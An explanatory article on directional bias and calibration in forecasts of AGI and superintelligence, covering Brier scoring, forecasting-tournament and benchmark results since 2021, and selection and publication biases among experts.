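# Biases in forecasting advanced AI: optimism, pessimism and calibrated preparedness

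## What it means for an AI forecast to be biased

A forecast of advanced AI is an estimate of when AI will reach some level of ability, or of what will happen to people once it does. Most forecasts concern either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work, though forecasters define it differently, and the choice of definition can change an estimate by decades. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers, AI companies and members of online forecasting sites publish estimates, and governments and funders use them to decide what to prepare for and how fast.

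Some critics accuse forecasters of a bias towards expecting advanced AI too soon, and others of expecting it too late. Critics also disagree about whether forecasters expect it to go too well or too badly. These accusations are easy to make and hard to check, partly because people often call a forecast "biased" when they mean only that it is wrong or too far from their own view.

### When it comes and whether it goes well

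A speed forecast is about when an AI capability arrives or how fast AI improves. An outcome forecast is about whether the results will be good or bad. People use "optimist" for both. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2024) sets aside the use of "techno-optimism" for a belief in rapid progress and keeps the word for beliefs about consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions) as "more pessimistic" than experts because they gave lower probabilities to the high test scores that AI went on to reach. Someone frightened of AI would call that a hopeful forecast. It is clearer to use "too early" or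 "too late" for errors about speed and to keep "optimism" and "pessimism" for outcomes.

Any view on how soon superintelligence will arrive can go with any view on how it will turn out. For example, a company founder and a safety researcher might both expect it by 2030, but the founder thinks it will cure most diseases and the researcher thinks humans will lose control of it. A hospital planner and a military historian might both expect it after 2100. The planner is optimistic because a century is plenty of time to learn how to use it, while the historian thinks rival states will by then be building it in secret with no safeguards.

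Forecasters also disagree separately about how AI will turn out and how fast it will develop. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people, half of them "concerned" and half "skeptical", argue about AI risk for eight weeks. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median concerned participant put an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median skeptic at 0.12%. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a major fall in population or well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. The wider definition accounts for some of that convergence, but timing accounts for a good deal of it, since the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045 and the skeptics in 2450. A forecast with a deadline depends partly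 on how fast the forecaster expects AI to develop, so a low probability of catastrophe may mean that they think AI is safe or only that they expect the harm to come after the deadline.

### One miss is not a lean

A forecaster has a directional bias if their errors, the gaps between forecast and outcome, tend to fall on the same side across many forecasts instead of cancelling out. A single error cannot show such a bias. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that the median forecast of AI test scores for 2025 was right or fairly close on four tests but 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, the cybersecurity test Cybench. This was probably partly because respondents overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to report progress on that test. A mistake of that kind is weak evidence of how well the same people would forecast mathematics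 scores.

If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, that one case can't show whether 70% was a bad estimate. Judging that takes a set of forecasts and their outcomes. Suppose three forecasters answer the same ten questions, all of the form "Will an AI system pass this test by the end of next year?" AI systems pass three of the five tests that look easier and two of the five that look harder.

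| Forecaster | Probability on each easier test (AI passes 3 of 5) | Probability on each harder test (AI passes 2 of 5) | Average forecast (AI passes 5 of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Boris | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Clara | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Anna has no directional bias, because her average forecast is 50% and AI passed half the tests. But she is overconfident, because her probabilities are too close to 0% and 100%. Outcomes she considered 90% likely happened 60% of the time, and those she considered 10% likely happened 40% of the time.

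Boris's forecasts are 20 points too low on both the easier and the harder tests. Since the questions are about whether AI will pass by a given date, he is biased towards expecting it to pass too late. Weather forecasters measure bias in the same way. The verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, defines bias as the correspondence between the mean forecast and the mean observation.

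Clara is well calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Anna and Boris are both poorly calibrated, for different reasons. Clara still has some error on every question, because she never said 0% or 100%. Forecasting skill also includes what CAWCR calls resolution, which here means the ability to tell an easy test from a hard one. A fourth person who answered 50% ten times would be perfectly calibrated on this set but would have no resolution.

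Ten questions are also too few to show that Boris is biased. Even if his probabilities had been exactly right and the questions independent, there would have been about a one in seven chance of AI passing five or more of the ten tests. Questions about AI are rarely independent, because a single strong new model can resolve half a dozen of them in the same direction within a week. Ten questions may therefore provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

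Forecasts can also be wrong because of noise, meaning random inconsistency in judgement, which needs a different remedy from bias. In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Ville Satopää and colleagues used four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies to separate bias from noise and from how much real information a forecaster extracts. They found that reducing noise played a surprising part in improving forecasts. Averaging several people's estimates reduces noise but does not correct a bias they all share.

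### The Brier score

The usual way to put a number on all this comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of forecasts expressed in terms of probability*, was worried about weather forecasters who shaded their forecasts to suit whatever scoring system their employer used. For a yes/no question the Brier score is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 10% about an event that then happens pays (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Saying 50% would have cost 0.25, and 90% only 0.01. (Brier's original version adds up the "yes" and the "no" sides and so gives exactly double.)

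On the ten tests, Anna leans the right way six times, scoring 0.01 each time, and the wrong way four times, scoring 0.81 each time, for an average of 0.33. Boris averages 0.28 and Clara 0.24. So Boris, who has a directional bias, beats Anna, who has none. Anna would also have done better by answering 50% to every question, which gives an average of 0.25.

The squaring is what makes honesty pay. Suppose that a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p. The score that this person should expect is

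q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, so the forecaster can only reduce the first, which is zero when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.21. Reporting 100% raises that to 0.30, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25. Brier wrote that a forecaster who states certainties his skill does not justify "is fooling nobody but himself". If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between p and the outcome, someone who believes 70% would have an incentive to exaggerate, because they would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if honest reporting gives the best expected score. Kolassa notes that the Brier score is a very common proper scoring rule but not the only one.

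### Optimism and pessimism as departures from the evidence

The same idea defines bias when the question is whether AI will turn out well. In October 2017 the European Parliament's technology assessment body held a workshop on AI and "rational optimism". The psychologist Steven Pinker opened it by arguing that life has been getting better and that there is good reason to expect this to continue (STOA, 2018). Häggström, one of four speakers who replied, held that optimism and pessimism are both "biased distortions of the evidence at hand", a position he restated in 2024.

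On this definition, a forecast's probability alone doesn't show whether it is biased. Häggström points out that a person who gives a 99% chance of things going well is not automatically an optimist in his sense. If the evidence supports 99%, then 99% is unbiased and 80% is pessimistic. Likewise, a high probability of disaster is not automatically pessimistic. *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, denies that its authors' fear of superintelligence comes from general pessimism, and says they worry about very few other things. That is relevant, since a habitual pessimist would presumably be gloomy about other technologies too. But a person can be optimistic about everything else and still be too pessimistic about AI, so the reply removes one explanation for a bias without showing that there is none.

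Outcome forecasts can also lean toward optimism on one question and pessimism on another. Häggström separates confidence that researchers can solve alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to have) from confidence that humanity can agree not to build an AI that might wipe it out. In his view, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who expected AGI within a few years, is hopeful about alignment and extremely pessimistic about cooperation with China, and gives too little argument for either position.

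Häggström allowed one exception in 2017, a kind of optimism that he was willing to call rational. It consists of holding a well-calibrated view of the future and its uncertainties, accepting that the future is not "written in stone", and acting on the working assumption that the chances of a good future may depend on what people do now. None of this raises the estimate. A researcher who puts the chance of a good outcome at 40%, and goes to work because she thinks that effort could make it 45%, is a rational optimist. One who tells herself 80% to keep her spirits up is not. It might be objected that the working assumption is itself a belief which the evidence could contradict. So it could, but "may depend" is a weak claim, and it would take a strong proof of helplessness to overturn it. (Which mistake does more damage, too much optimism or too little, is a separate matter that bears on how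 to prepare.)

### Scoring something that happens once

A forecast's departure from the evidence is easiest to see after the event, and superintelligence has not arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, makes the same point about AGI: it is a one-time event, so there are no past arrivals against which to check anyone's calibration. Even the arrival of superintelligence will provide only one result, which is not enough to distinguish skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

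Until superintelligence exists, a forecast of its arrival date can be shown to be too early but not too late. A prediction that it would arrive by 2020 has already failed, but even if a prediction of 2080 is much too late, nobody can show that yet. A critic who counts failed predictions will therefore find a bias toward early dates whether or not there is one.

Outcome forecasts are harder to score. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts that predicted it. If no catastrophe comes by 2100, the concerned group's 20% forecast in the 2023 study will receive a Brier penalty of 0.04 and the skeptics' 0.12% almost nothing. That difference is smaller than the penalty for a 50% forecast on a single coin toss. A long record on other questions also does little to show whether a forecaster's small probabilities are accurate. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential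 risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never forecasts below 1%. They calculate that each would have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to rank the two correctly with 95% confidence. The number is that high partly because the two answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, it would drop to something like a hundred thousand, which is still far more than anyone will answer.

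Some researchers avoid the long wait for outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. It has worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. AI as Normal Technology objects that, for AI risk, the method solves neither the problem of rare events nor the lack of comparable past cases. Forecasters who share a bias could also score well by predicting one another's biased forecasts.

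Forecasts can also change the outcome they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Chipmakers turned it into a schedule they had to keep. If a warning about AI leads people to avert the danger, the warning will look like a false alarm in the record.

That leaves nearer-term questions, such as those about test scores, competition results and costs. By the institute's latest count, 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament had known answers, and both experts and superforecasters had mostly underestimated progress in AI. Consistent errors in one direction across many such questions are evidence about longer-term forecasts, especially those that rest on the same judgement, such as a date for AGI derived from the trend in test scores.

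It is much less certain how far skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range questions. Sarma and colleagues note that a person may be well calibrated on short, sharply worded questions and poorly calibrated on distant, vague ones. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that if someone with a superb record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, the record would be no reason to believe it. There is little direct evidence. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on whether people with short-range skill can forecast at long range. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. This does not prove that skill fails to transfer,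 but it does mean that nobody can yet settle the argument about risk by siding with whoever scored best. Nearly all the AI questions with known answers are about what AI can do by when, so they can reveal bias about the speed of progress long before they reveal bias about outcomes.

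## Which way forecasts of AI progress have erred

Since about 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's scores on tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, in effect expecting these abilities too late. The record on other subjects is more mixed. Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, correctly expected little effect on GDP and jobs so far, and expected some political and social changes too soon.

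### AI and climate technology in the 2022 tournament

Forecasters who expect too little of AI might expect too little of every new technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament can be used to check this, because participants also forecast climate technology. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive argument. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

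Four of these were about AI's results on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how likely each group had thought the results that actually occurred:

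| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts were better on all four outcomes, though none was as high as 50%. Not every result is very surprising, since events given a 43.5% chance happen often. The Olympiad result is the most striking, because superforecasters gave it about one chance in 43.

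By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. The AI results are therefore weak evidence that experts forecast better in general, and the climate results are evidence against the idea that forecasters underestimate progress in all technology. One possible reason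 for the difference is that companies need years to build hydrogen plants but can test a new AI model as soon as they have trained it, though two climate questions are too few to establish this.

### Mathematics and programming since 2025

Many forecasters only partly corrected themselves after the surprises of 2022 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In November and December 2025, the institute asked the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey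 closed.

The test behind this apparent five-year error had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post. The experts' 2026 forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they were off by about three, and later problem sets may be harder. Their 2030 forecast is more revealing, because they expected only about three more problems to be solved after four further years of progress. A quarter of the superforecasters, however, expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

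FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, so the error on it is harder to attribute to a small test. Benjamin Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he joined LEAP in August 2025 and forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel forecast lower scores. The top score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

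Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, graded superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself against 18 months of progress. Three of his own five formal forecasts fell within his ranges, and the other two were far too low. Of the looser figures in his March 2025 article, he judges about three to have been on track and three or four too slow. Todd chose the forecasts and graded them himself, so the sample isn't neutral, and the result suits someone who had been accused of believing the hype. Scoring early also tends to identify more forecasts as too slow, because in October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but one that was too high could still come true.

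His reasons for his own errors are useful all the same, since other people probably made the same mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about test scores in the wrong way. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% takes the score to 20%, but it is easy to add two points and expect 12%. (This works only at the low end of a test, since a score of 60% can't double.)

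The largest miss concerned open problems in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. He writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The LEAP experts were closer but apparently still too slow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

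The median of 2054 is the date by which the typical researcher thought the chance would reach 50%, and many presumably allowed a few percent for the next two or three years. Even so, a gap of 28 years is very large. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but so many people make predictions about AI that a few will be right by luck.

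### The record before ChatGPT

The claim that experts always underestimate AI covers a longer period than this evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that AI's capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade". The first large survey of AI researchers does not fit that claim very well.

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In 2023 the writer Scott Alexander graded their median dates in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that six were too early and six too late. The scientists had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right. Only one milestone fell outside their range of dates. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by 2023, but it hadn't.

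The errors were evenly balanced then, but they have since shifted toward predicting progress too late. In 2016, the scientists predicted that AI would prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and AI's results in mathematics in 2026 came about 40 years earlier.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey lists further rounds in 2022, 2023 and 2024, the last of which produced the 2054 estimate. When Alexander graded the 2022 round in 2023, nine of the 32 milestones had happened, all of them sooner than the median forecast. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the forecasts were too late, because the earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, so no forecast could yet have proved too early.

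A better test is to count the milestones that arrived when researchers had thought there was less than a 10% chance of their coming so soon. If the researchers had been well calibrated, this would have happened to about one milestone in ten, or three of the 32, but it happened to eight. Three of the nine events had already taken place when the researchers answered. These included a poker program's victory over champions in 2019, which they expected in 2027, so some of them had either not kept up with the field or assumed that the question meant something harder. ChatGPT then reached five more milestones within three months of the survey, which researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

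Alexander suggests that many researchers were picking a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of estimating a date. In 2016 they predicted that tasks that sounded moderately hard were five to ten years away, and in 2022 they did much the same. The predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later over that period, when it should have stayed the same unless the researchers had learned something new. The habit caused little error in 2016, because the tasks were about that far off, but by 2022 some of them were months away. This habit makes predicted dates too early when progress is slow and too late when it is fast, so the direction of the error depends on the period as well as on the forecaster.

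Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran forecasting contests between 2021 and 2023 that included MATH and MMLU, and forecasters also underestimated progress in these. Accounts differ on which group did worst. Sarma and colleagues write that superforecasters from the company Hypermind had the largest errors and underestimated progress again in the second year, while machine-learning researchers improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress by more than the forecasters did. The contests are therefore stronger evidence that people underestimate progress than of which group does so most.

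### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The clearest exception to the pattern on test scores comes from people who already expected AI to advance quickly. Around the start of 2025 the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, mostly followers of its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

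| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

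The forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Some reasoned that AI companies were working hard to do well on the test, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the score stopped near 81%. It advises forecasters not to learn much from this one miss, which seems fair because the forecast was only seven points too high.

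The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly an accident, because two opposite errors roughly cancelled in the overall median. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those made afterwards were about 10 points too high. The later respondents had seen a sudden jump and expected more of the same, the opposite of Todd's mistake.

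About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true score. On average across the five tests, 81% of the ranges contained it. That is very good calibration, and it suggests that forecasters don't inevitably underestimate how fast test scores will improve. It probably helped that these respondents were looking only a year ahead and had a strong interest in AI.

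People have also overestimated how useful AI already is. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures AI's abilities, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of nearly 40%.

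The trial covered one kind of work with the tools of early 2025. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because many programmers were by then unwilling to take on some tasks that they might have to do without AI. So the belief that AI saved time was wrong when the programmers first expressed it, but may have become true within about a year.

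Forecasters have done worse still on how society will respond. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He was right about the size of the largest training run in 2024 and about chatbots developing into agents that write notes to themselves. But he also expected a great surge of AI propaganda, which was smaller than he feared, and an internet split into separate ideological camps, which didn't happen.

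The annual State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions a year later, has a similar record. With half credit for partly correct predictions, the reports from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on AI companies and products and 63% on research, but only 38% each on geopolitics and investment. This is slight evidence that politics is harder to predict, because the geopolitics and investment scores rest on four predictions each, and the reports scored 67% on six predictions about policy. Their misses were more often about timing than direction. For example, the 2023 report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this happened later.

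Famous predictions have also often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five with known outcomes, and four of them failed, including company leaders' predictions for 2025. But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims about the near future are the most likely to fail quickly.

### Revenue, growth and jobs

Forecasters badly underestimated AI companies' revenue, although it depends on what millions of customers choose to do and so might seem closer to politics than to test scores. AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the latest month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the answer did so, the worst result in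 the survey.

Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure. Respondents were shown revenue of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so an up-to-date starting point would have removed only about a fifth of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a single year.

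This happened again in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and that it passed $100 billion by July. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $20 billion, slightly above even the $18 billion in *AI 2027*, a scenario of exceptionally fast progress. But Todd thinks his own median forecast for the industry's revenue, $225 billion at the end of 2026, may prove too high.

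Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. This was fairly easy to get right, because large economies rarely change much in two years. It is also compatible with the surprise about revenue, because sales of $100 billion a year are enormous for two young companies but equal only about a third of one percent of US output. AI revenue could exceed every forecast for some time before economists could see much effect in national statistics.

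Forecasters underestimated the use of AI at work, but by much less than they underestimated revenue. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%.

### How much the misses prove

Four wrong forecasts in one direction look like strong evidence of bias. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent of one another, the probability that the superforecasters gave to all of them happening would be

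0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 3 in 100,000. The same calculation for the experts gives about 2 in 1,000. On those figures, nobody could reasonably blame the superforecasters' errors on bad luck.

But the results were not independent. All four depended on language models improving quickly after 2022, as companies spent far more on them and trained them to work through problems in steps. A model that solves more MATH problems will usually do better at the Olympiad too. Epoch AI similarly notes that scores on the tests in the AI Digest survey rise together, perhaps because the tests all reflect one underlying capability.

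If the results were so closely linked that an Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold alone, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. These are upper limits, because all four results together can't be more likely than the least likely one. For the superforecasters, the chance is therefore between 0.003% and 2.3%, depending on how closely the results were linked. Even 2.3% is low enough to suggest that something was wrong with their forecasts, while the experts' 8.6% could easily be bad luck.

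Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help much. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ (0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together), then n forecasts tell us as much about the average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four tests are worth 1.6 independent tests, and a hundred are worth just under two. However many tests forecasters are scored on, the number never exceeds 1/ρ, which in this case is two. Nobody knows the real correlation between errors about AI, but it is unlikely to be small. The hundreds of mathematics problems that AI solved in 2026 may likewise count as only one or two surprises for a forecaster.

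Forecasts from different years are better evidence because forecasters could learn from their mistakes in between. They underestimated progress in Steinhardt's contests from 2021, in the tournament and the researcher survey of 2022, and again in the LEAP survey of late 2025. The LEAP experts knew how far the earlier forecasts had fallen short and were still too cautious. This repeated error is the best evidence of a real tendency to predict that AI will reach given test scores later than it does. But all these rounds took place during a single boom in language models. If progress slows, the same forecasters could overestimate it on dozens of tests at once.

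People who forecast AI test scores several years ahead underestimated them the most, while AI Digest's respondents, who forecast one year ahead, mostly avoided this error. Forecasters underestimated progress on open mathematical problems by much more, but that evidence rests largely on one sudden advance. Revenue forecasts have also been too low two years running, though both years were part of the same boom. Forecasts for GDP and jobs have not shown a similar error, and predictions of little change have been accurate so far.

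In forecasts about politics and public opinion, the known errors are mostly predictions that change would come too soon, although few predictions have been scored and much of the grading is subjective. Moving every date in an AI forecast earlier because of what happened on the MATH benchmark would probably make the dates for test scores more accurate and the dates for public reaction less accurate.

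## Reading a published forecast: who made it and what was asked

Correcting a forecast for known errors helps only if the reader knows what its date refers to. A year such as 2040 might come from a company founder speaking on stage or from a survey of thousands of researchers. It might refer to machines that can do most office work or to machines that can do every job. It might be the year the forecaster thinks most likely or the year by which they think the chance reaches 50%. Any of these differences can shift a date by years, and some by decades.

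### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. All three deadlines passed without such a machine, and people still cite these predictions as a reason to distrust any early date for AGI.

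But Simon and Minsky were not typical of their field. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives his results: 1% chose ten years, 17% chose twenty, 19% chose fifty and 25% chose more than fifty. The other 38% of answers are unknown. Although few people remember the poll, far more respondents expected a wait of fifty years or longer than of twenty years or less.

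Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for patterns in 95 predictions made since 1950 about human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single date, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 predictions that the two researchers classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and so did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to forecasts of when AI would arrive.

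That conclusion rested on a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, they had misread a column in their spreadsheet, and both of them agreed. The column recorded how each person had reached a prediction, for example from a model or from an expert's unexplained judgement, and not whether the person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and at least four other people appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's occupation:

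| Forecaster | Human-level AI 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a good deal, though each contains few predictions. Armstrong thought that all of them except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. A cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough off that nobody can prove it wrong before the researcher retires. We can't tell from the data whether that is the reason. A 1970 forecast of AGI in twenty years would have been wrong, but that wouldn't settle whether the same forecast made in 2010 was wrong too.

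### Who becomes an expert and whose predictions people hear

People who expect fast progress in a field are more likely to join it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses "optimistic" to mean expecting AI soon. It reports that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI, and that people outside AI gave dates several decades later still.

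Such a gap can exist even if researchers as a whole are not biased in either direction. Suppose 10 of 100 researchers work on AGI because they expect it early, and their predicted dates are 18 years too early on average. If the other 90 are two years too late on average, the errors cancel out in a survey of all 100. But the predictions that reach the public will be too early on average if the ten make a large share of them. Of the 41 public statements since 2000 that AI Impacts counted, 13 came from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and 12 from everyone else.

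AGI researchers may also know more about AGI, in which case their earlier dates could be more accurate. AI Impacts could not rule this out, so it treated two decades as the probable maximum for the bias between the two kinds of researcher.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a more recent review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers forecasts from five groups, three of which used the same definition of AGI. Two of those three still differed by nearly twenty years. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. A year later, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with excellent records and a strong interest in AI, gave a 25% chance by about 2029. Here too, selection may explain only part of the gap, because Samotsvety's members had studied AI more closely and ChatGPT had appeared between the two forecasts.

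Early dates also attract more attention. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that someone who expects AGI in ten years has much more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. People who collect predictions can add to the problem by leaving out negative ones. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. One collection included Kurzweil's "yes" as a forecast of 2029 but omitted Kapor's "no", which had no date.

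Surveys should be less affected by publication bias, because people who expect AGI late answer them too. AI Impacts found that the median date in surveys was less than a decade later than the median date in public statements, and took the gap as a very rough estimate of this bias.

A third suspicion is that forecasters predict the technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, called this the Maes–Garreau law. The computer scientist Pattie Maes had reportedly compared the years in which forecasters expected people to be able to upload their minds to computers with the years in which those forecasters would turn 70. She reportedly found that they matched, but nobody kept her data.

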